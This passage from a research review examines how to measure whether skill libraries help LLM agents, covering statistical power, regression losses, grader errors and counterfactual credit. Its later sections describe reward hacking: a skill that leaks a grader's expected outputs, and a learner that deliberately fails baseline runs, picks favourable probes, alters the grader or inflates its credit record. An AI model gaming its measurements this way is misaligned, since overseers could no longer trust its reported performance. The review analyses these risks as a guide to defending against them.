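| Skip skills if the score without them is at least 80% | +2.92 pp | +4.5 pp | +0.12 pp (−0.67 to +0.93) |
| Load skills if a statistical model predicts a gain | +2.95 pp | +6.5 pp | −0.01 pp (−0.85 to +0.87) |
| Use whichever condition scored higher | +5.24 pp | +9.7 pp | −1.61 pp (−3.01 to −0.16) |

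The last rule looked best on the recorded runs but was the worst on the held-out runs. It skipped the skills in cells where the two conditions tied, but many of those cells benefited from skills in the held-out runs.

The statistical model in the second row used the score without skills, the harness and features of the skill files, such as their size, to predict the gain. Zhang and Long trained it on some cells and applied it to others, which is usually a good safeguard. It didn't help here because each cell's score without skills influenced the decision and also counted towards that cell's result.

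A related model for predicting losses had mostly learned to recognise particular tasks. Among cells where a loss was possible, it ranked a cell with a loss above one without a loss 65% of the time. On tasks it had not seen in training, this fell to 52%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

These results don't rule out a small benefit from choosing when to load skills, since the interval for the first rule reaches almost one point. Zhang and Long also chose the rules' settings after looking at all the runs, so a test on new data would be stronger.

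The same error can affect a skill library. If a learner tests twenty edits on a few runs each and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually overstate the edit's effect. The learner needs to estimate that effect from new runs.

### How many runs a decision needs

SkillMaster keeps an edit if its utility over four probe tasks is above zero. Suppose the edit has no effect, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each task, and we ignore the number of steps. The edit then passes if the agent succeeds on more probes with the new library than with the old one. The two counts are equal with probability 70/256, or 27%. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be higher, so the useless edit passes with probability (1 − 70/256)/2, or 36%.

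The same calculation gives the chances for edits that do have an effect, if the agent succeeds 50% of the time with the old library:

| True success rate with the edit | Chance that the edit passes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 60% |

The test is more likely to accept better edits, but it would still reject two in five edits that add 20 points. An agent that proposed five useless edits and had each tested separately would get at least one accepted 90% of the time. Counting steps would raise the chance of accepting a useless edit to nearly half, because small differences in speed break most of the ties.

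Using more probes does not by itself keep out useless edits. With 16 probes instead of four, the test gets better at telling useful edits from harmful ones, but a useless edit passes 43% of the time because ties are rarer. To keep useless edits out, the learner has to require a minimum margin. With four probes and a required margin of three successes, a useless edit passes only 3.5% of the time, but an edit that adds 20 points passes only 10% of the time. A learner needs many more runs to avoid both kinds of error.

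The usual formula for the number of runs $n$ in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate and $d$ is the size of the effect. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a success rate near 50%:

| Effect to detect | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
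| 20 pp | about 100 |
| 10 pp | about 390 |
| 5 pp | about 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting a 5-point effect for every skill in a library of 100 would take about 159,000 runs, even if every skill were compared against the same 1,570 runs with the full library. The learner would have to repeat these runs once the policy had changed enough to make the results outdated.

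These figures treat every run as an independent draw with a 50% chance of success. Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, its overall success rate is still 50%, but each task's results vary much less from run to run. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 565 runs per condition. Starting both runs of a pair from the same state can reduce the number further by cancelling the noise they share.

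### What pass rates hide

Even a precisely measured lift shows only gains minus losses. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, count the two separately. They had three agents attempt 486 office tasks (spreadsheet edits and questions about US Treasury documents) without skills and with each of three skill libraries. Of the 4,374 comparisons, 553 went from failure without skills to success with them, and 324 went from success to failure. The losses cancelled 59% of the gains.

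With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the three libraries gained 10, 11 and 12 of the document questions and lost 2, 4 and 7. The library with the fewest gains had the best overall result because it lost the fewest.

Some of these changes would have occurred without any skills. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and a task with a 50% success rate will succeed in one run and fail in an identical second run a quarter of the time. The three libraries also share a single run without skills, so one lucky success in that run can count as a loss for each library. Repeating the runs without skills would have shown how many changes to expect by chance. Only 3 of the 18 overall differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and all three were gains by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

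The grading program also made errors. In 32 of the 243 spreadsheet losses, the agent's formula was correct but used a function the program couldn't calculate.

Tank and Nama also looked for effects of skills that the agent never opened. The harness keeps a short description of every skill in the context and loads the full text only when the agent opens the skill. On one question about customs duties, the agent correctly answered 37.708% without skills. With each of the three libraries, it answered 38.757% without opening any skill. Two of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have steered the agent towards different figures.

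Of the 81 losses on document questions, 14 were attributed to skill descriptions alone. The evidence for any one of these cases is often weak. One sign used to identify them is that the same task fails with several skill libraries, but this would also happen if the run without skills, which the comparisons share, had succeeded by luck. Descriptions may also help. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 rarely opened skills for spreadsheet tasks, yet with one library it solved 62 tasks it had failed without skills and failed 35 it had solved. It opened no skill in 52 of the 62 newly solved tasks.

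If a skill's description has effects of its own, a run that hides only the skill's full text isn't a true run without the skill. Tank and Nama recommend three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with the full text available.

Most of the losses on document questions, 59 of 81, occurred when the agent opened a skill and then misread the source material. In one case, the agent had to subtract one spending figure from another. Without skills, it read 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it misread 549 as 949 and answered 542. A single author assigned the cause of each loss by reading the records, and no second reader checked them.

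A skill can also change how far an agent gets on a task it fails with or without the skill. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) measures this with a checklist for each SkillsBench task. One language model wrote each checklist from the task's instructions and grading program, and another judged from the record of a run which items the agent had completed. The score is the number of completed items divided by the number the judge could decide.

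Qin and colleagues compared 1,946 pairs of runs, each with one run using skills and one without. In 879 pairs the agent failed both times, so their pass rates did not differ. With skills, the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in about 184 of these pairs (20.9%) and fell by more than 0.10 in about 164 (18.7%).

One would expect this near balance if skills had no average effect on these tasks and scores differed from run to run. Qin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.10 to be well above the scoring noise, which they put at 0.037. But that figure seems to measure how much the score varies when the judge rates the same run again. Scores could vary much more between separate attempts by the agent. To attribute the changes to skills, one would need the same comparison between pairs of runs without skills.

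The checklist is also only a moderate guide to progress. Its scores had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.22 when the model gave one overall rating. The records are part of the problem, because people who read them without knowing the official result rated failed runs almost as highly as successful ones, with averages of 7.9 and 8.9 out of 10.

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a way to compare an agent's actions as well as its scores. The same agent does the same task with and without a skill. The method then converts the records of both runs into events, such as reading a file or executing a command, and sorts these events into phases of the task, which can show where the runs diverged. The paper cautions that this pairing controls for the task and the agent but not for all the randomness, so even a clear divergence may have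 nothing to do with the skill.

### Harmful skills in a large library

SkillsBench gives the agent skills that people chose for the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that agents in practice have to choose from whatever library is installed, and it proposes testing no skill, a curated skill and automatic choice as separate conditions.

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive a whole library on every task. Its main test, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps, such as those for shopping, music and payments. In one task, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit a small countertop. It failed with the full library, which included a rule for checking music playback on Spotify, and succeeded when the researchers hid that rule and one other.

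Wang and colleagues measured each skill's effect by running the agent with 12 random selections from the library on each of 15 development tasks. Each skill had a 40% chance of being included, so each task had runs with and without it. For over 90% of the 103 skills in GPT-5.1's library, the measured effect varied by at least 40 points across tasks, and they conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and does harm on others.

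The measurements are too noisy to support that conclusion. A typical estimate compares about five runs with about seven, so its standard error can be as large as 29 points. With errors of that size, the highest and lowest of 15 estimates would differ by about 100 points on average even if the skill did nothing. Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that nearly every useless skill would exceed the 40-point threshold. They also calculate that a test of one skill on one task would detect a true 30-point effect only 38.5% of the time.

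The evidence about whole libraries is mixed. On 417 difficult AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time without a library and 49.9% with one. That difference of about 11 tasks could easily be due to chance. A library built by the same method raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on these tasks by 16.1 points.

Hiding skills on new tasks gives better evidence that some of them do harm. For each test task, Wang and colleagues predicted every skill's effect from similar development tasks and hid the skills they expected to do harm. On 168 test tasks, this raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 69.9% to 77.4%. Hiding the skills predicted to help most instead lowered the success rate by 4.7 points, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from a shorter prompt. Wang and colleagues estimated the effects without using the test tasks, which avoids the false gain that comes from choosing which skills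 to hide and measuring success on the same runs.

The improvement is still only about 13 tasks and has no error bars. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. On the difficult tasks, GPT-5.1's overall success rate with the full method is 66.4%, but its rates at the three difficulty levels are 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3%. An overall rate can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

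These results don't contradict the lack of significant losses in SkillsBench, because the two studies tested different things:

| | Zhang and Long | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Written by people and chosen for the task | Mostly written by a language model and given to the agent on every task |
| Comparison | All of a task's skills or none of them | One skill included or left out, with a random selection of the others |
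| Runs behind each estimate | At most three per condition in each configuration, pooled over configurations | 12 per development task, with one model |
| Correction for multiple tests | Yes | No |

The skills in SkillsBench are chosen for each task, so a task about earthquakes would not come with a rule about Spotify. Human-written skills may therefore rarely do serious harm on those tasks, while a large library given to the agent on every task includes many skills that get in the way. The SkillsBench comparison would also miss a harmful skill if the other skills for the same task offset the harm.

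## What counterfactual credit does not protect against

A skill's credit is the difference between two measured scores, one with the skill and one without, so it can reward the wrong thing however narrow its error bars become with more runs. The score without the skill may have fallen, the grader that produced both scores may be wrong, or the learner may have influenced the measurement.

### When the baseline falls

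Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks without a certain skill and 70% with it, so the skill's credit is 10 percentage points. Training then continues with the skill always in the context, so the agent never practices without it. If the agent's completion rate without the skill falls to 40% while its rate with the skill stays at 70%, the credit triples to 30 points even though the agent is no better at its tasks.

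This is only an argument, since nobody appears to have shown that training with a skill lowers the score without it. The closest evidence suggests otherwise. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with skills, and without them it did about as well as an agent trained with no library. It seems more likely that the score without the skill rises during training, but by less than it would have if the policy had practiced without the skill. That would also inflate the credit.

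Credit changes as a policy learns. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train an agent to answer questions by searching and reading passages. They compare each decision with an alternative, let a frozen copy of the policy finish both runs, and use the difference in final score as credit. On a scale where a fully correct answer is worth 1, the credit differed from its up-to-date value by 0.010 on average after one training update and by 0.039 after eight. These figures measure only the size of the change, not whether credit tends to rise or fall.

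The difference between scores with and without skills can also hide a decline in both. *VISE* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) evaluated skills from an earlier method twice on the same 85 tasks. The average score with skills fell from 52.4 to 46.4 out of 100, while the gain over no skills barely changed, from 10.2 to 10.0 points. An appendix lists different scores without skills, which would make the gains 6.7 and 8.8, but those scores also fell.

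In the example, the agent would lose 30 points without the skill, so 30 points is still the right figure for deciding whether to delete it now. But it is the wrong reward for the edit that added the skill, because most of those points come from the policy's growing dependence on the skill.

One remedy is to keep a copy of the policy from before the skill arrived and use its score as the baseline. The copy still completes 60% of the tasks without the skill, so the credit stays at 10 points. But like any stored baseline, it credits the skill with whatever the policy learns later. Let $w$ and $b$ be the later policy's scores with and without the skill, and $b_0$ the frozen policy's score without it. Then

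$$w - b_0 = (w - b) + (b - b_0)$$

The first bracket is the credit against the current policy. The second is the change in the policy's own competence without the skill, which is negative if the policy has become dependent and positive if it has improved. Some invented cases:

| Case | Frozen policy, no skill | Later policy, no skill | Later policy, with skill | Credit against later policy | Credit against frozen policy |
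|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy becomes dependent | 60% | 40% | 70% | +30 pp | +10 pp |
| Useless skill, policy improves | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0 pp | +20 pp |
| Policy absorbs the skill | 60% | 85% | 85% | 0 pp | +25 pp |

In the last row, some of the 25 points may be due to what the policy learned from the skill. Measuring how many would require training a second policy from the same starting point without the skill. The same test could show that the dependent policy would have reached 75% if trained without the skill, which would mean that training with it lowered the result by 5 points. But this takes a whole training run per skill, and chance differences between training runs may be larger than the effect of one skill. It takes less compute to track both brackets separately and to include runs without the skill in training, as SkillC does.

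### When the grader is wrong

A measured score is the true score plus the grader's error. If the grader adds 5 points to every score, subtracting the score without the skill from the score with it removes them. But if the skill causes the error, the error becomes part of the skill's credit.

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts any list, and the grader tries it on three fixed lists. Without skills, the agent writes a correct function half the time. A skill that contains the three expected outputs lets the agent pass every time with a function that works on no other list. The skill's credit is +50 points, but its true effect is −50 points. More runs would only measure the +50 more precisely. The SkillsBench skills that disclosed grading requirements were a milder case, because the agent still had to do the work.

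Reward hacking is the exploitation of a faulty score. Crediting each step separately might reduce it, since a step would get nothing for merely looking useful. Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, proposed combining such credit with rewards from automatic checks for agents that learn "shortcut actions that satisfy terminal checks". The revised paper, by Meng, Sun and colleagues, has a new title and a narrower claim. Its abstract reports more correct answers with complete evidence but contains no claim about shortcuts.

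The revised method gives a final score of 1 only if the answer is correct and the agent names exactly the right supporting passages. Replaying every decision would be expensive, so the method predicts the credit of each decision and replays a random selection, about 14% in one large batch. If $d$ is the predicted credit, $q$ the probability of a replay and $D$ the difference in score that the replay measures, the credit is

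$$\hat\Delta = \begin{cases} d + \dfrac{D - d}{q} & \text{if the method replays the decision} \\ d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the measured difference averages 0.3 and the method replays the decision 20% of the time. The credit then averages 0.1 + (0.3 − 0.1)/0.2 = 1.1 with a replay and is 0.1 without one. The overall average is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. However, a few replayed decisions get very large corrections. In the same batch, 1% of the decisions accounted for 26% of the weight in the update.

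Training also includes two penalties, one for unsupported claims in the final answer and one for trying to read data reserved for the grader. Meng and colleagues switched the credit and the penalties on and off separately, using questions that require two to four linked facts:

| Counterfactual credit | Penalties | Correct answers with complete evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 30.1% | 17.3% |
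| On | Off | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Off | On | 31.0% | 9.6% |
| On | On | 36.8% | 6.3% |

Credit raised the share of fully supported answers by an average of 5.9 points, and the penalties raised it by 0.8. The penalties had the larger effect on unsupported claims, lowering them by 7.7 points compared with 3.3 for credit. Most of the reduction therefore came from the penalties, which directly target the unwanted behaviour.

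Credit did help reduce unsupported claims. In a human audit, three raters who didn't know which method had produced each answer found unsupported or contradictory statements in 12.2% of answers from the agent trained with penalties alone and 7.7% from the agent trained with penalties and credit. But the score already required complete evidence, so better credit should teach the agent to provide it. The result doesn't show what better credit would do under a score that rewarded a shortcut.

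The method depends heavily on its grader. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the grader's verdicts during training, the share of fully supported answers fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the level of the agent with neither credit nor penalties. They expect wrong verdicts to be the main cause of failure in real use. A grader fault that a skill can exploit could be worse than corrupted verdicts, because training would favour the skills that exploit it.

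Even the uncorrupted grader made mistakes, and they affected some methods more than others. It accepts only one set of supporting passages per question, though other sets may also prove the answer. For each method, a review covered 120 correct answers that the grader had rejected for their evidence. The evidence was valid in 27 of them for the full method and in 11 for the agent trained with penalties alone, so the comparison probably made the full method look slightly worse than it was.

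### Revising skills without the grader

A skill is less likely to exploit a grader's faults if the grader has no part in writing it. VISE revises skills without using a grader. Each skill consists of executable scripts and written instructions for using them. A language model reads the scripts' source code and lists what each operation does, when it applies, how to use it and where it fails. It compares this list with the instructions, the task request and the record of an earlier run, then adds missing instructions and corrects wrong ones without changing the scripts.

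In one task, the agent had to count objects in video frames. The original skill gave only general advice to inspect the scripts, and the agent ran the counting script on a single frame, after it had already written its results file. The revised skill included instructions to run the script on every frame for every type of object and read the printed counts. The agent followed these instructions and built its results from the counts.

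Liu and colleagues added VISE to four existing revision methods and tested them on SkillsBench and a second benchmark. Average success was 9.1 to 13.4 points higher than with the same methods without VISE or grader feedback, and 0.8 to 9.2 points higher than with the best form of grader feedback. The percentages imply that the VISE results cover four to six fewer tasks out of 183, and counting those tasks as failures would erase the smallest of these advantages. Two of the four methods also did better in their original form than with VISE, scoring 52.0% compared with 51.0% and 54.4% compared with 51.4%.

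The final results still come from the benchmarks' own graders, so VISE doesn't show that the gains are genuine, though there is some indirect evidence that they are. Liu and colleagues made 233 variants of the SkillsBench tasks, with different file formats, data or requirements and a matching grader for each. Without further revision, the skills from VISE succeeded on 61 to 67% of the variants, compared with 46 to 49% for those revised without it. A trick that depended on one grader's quirks would be less likely to work on these variants.

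VISE also doesn't measure whether an edit helped. A learner could use VISE to write edits and then measure their credit with a grader. The grader's faults could still affect which edits the learner keeps, but its feedback would no longer shape what the edits contain.

### When the learner can influence the measurement

If a learner gets more reward for higher credit, training favours anything that raises the credit, including changes to the measurement. This requires no intention to cheat, as with EURISKO's H59, which Lenat stopped with protected code. Four parts of the measurement have to stay outside the learner's control:

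| Part of the measurement | How a learner could raise its credit |
|---|---|
| Choice of probe tasks | Choose tasks where the edit happens to help |
| Runs without the skill | Perform worse in these runs |
| Grader | Change its rules or obtain its expected answers |
| Record of credit | Enter a higher value or claim another skill's success |

The choice of tasks is easy to protect if a separate program draws them at random after the learner has finished its edit. The grader and the record can be kept where the learner has no access. The runs without the skill are harder to protect, because the learner has to make them itself. Suppose an edit is useless, and the agent can succeed half the time with or without it. If the agent instead fails every run without the edit, the edit gets 50 points of credit. Training would encourage this if the reward for the edit also applied to the agent's actions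 in those runs. To prevent this, the designer can reward the agent's actions in those runs only by the runs' own scores, or have a frozen copy of the policy make the runs, although a frozen copy eventually becomes an outdated baseline.

The alternative in a comparison needs similar protection. Meng and colleagues choose it using only what happened before the decision. When they let this choice depend on the action the agent took, the share of fully supported answers fell from 36.8% to 35.3%.

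### A system that rewrites its own standards

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) lets a system rewrite much of its procedure for improving skills, but not the scoring. The procedure is itself a written skill. An agent follows it to study failed runs, write one or two new versions of a skill, test them, send them to a separate reviewer for checking, and choose which version to keep. The agent can also use the procedure to rewrite the procedure itself. A rewritten procedure's score is the average gain of the skills it produces, calculated as their final scores minus their starting scores. The language model's weights never change, so the model can't lose its ability to work without a skill.

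In one case, the original procedure had accepted two new versions of a skill for exporting parts of a 3D scene, although the grader kept reporting the same geometry error. The second version had only tied with the first. The agent rewrote the procedure to keep a tied version only if a run showed progress on the error that version was meant to fix. The procedure's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. When the agent later used the final procedure on 83 SkillsBench tasks, it selected 54% of tied versions, compared with 83% under the original procedure. The pass rate rose from 55.9% to 60.7%.

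This shows that a system can make its own standard of evidence stricter when it doesn't control the scoring, plausibly because accepting useless changes led to worse skills, which lowered the external score. Tao and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the stricter standard, but they didn't test it separately. They compared whole procedures, and the final one also had the agent track intermediate scores and recurring errors.

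The improvement is about 20 more successes in 415 runs, with no error bars. If all five runs of a task used the same skill, four tasks that went from failing every run to passing every run would be enough to produce it. Results improved in four of the eight subject areas and got worse in three. The 3D-scene task used to improve the procedure also seems to be among the 83 test tasks.

The agent can't change the grader, so Tao and colleagues argue that the gains can't come from reward tampering. But the original procedure lets the agent read the tests and reference solutions for the training tasks. The agent fixed the 3D-scene skill partly by studying how the reference solution assigned and positioned the parts. That may be a sound way to learn what the task requires, but the same access could help the agent write a skill that exploits a faulty test.

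The rules for reviewing and selecting skills can also be revised. The reviewer has to check that a rewritten procedure still includes its essential duties, but no program enforces this. The rules became stricter in this case, but it is unknown whether they would with a noisy or faulty grader. The new rule requires progress on the error that the grader reported, so a skill could meet it by making a faulty test pass without solving the task.
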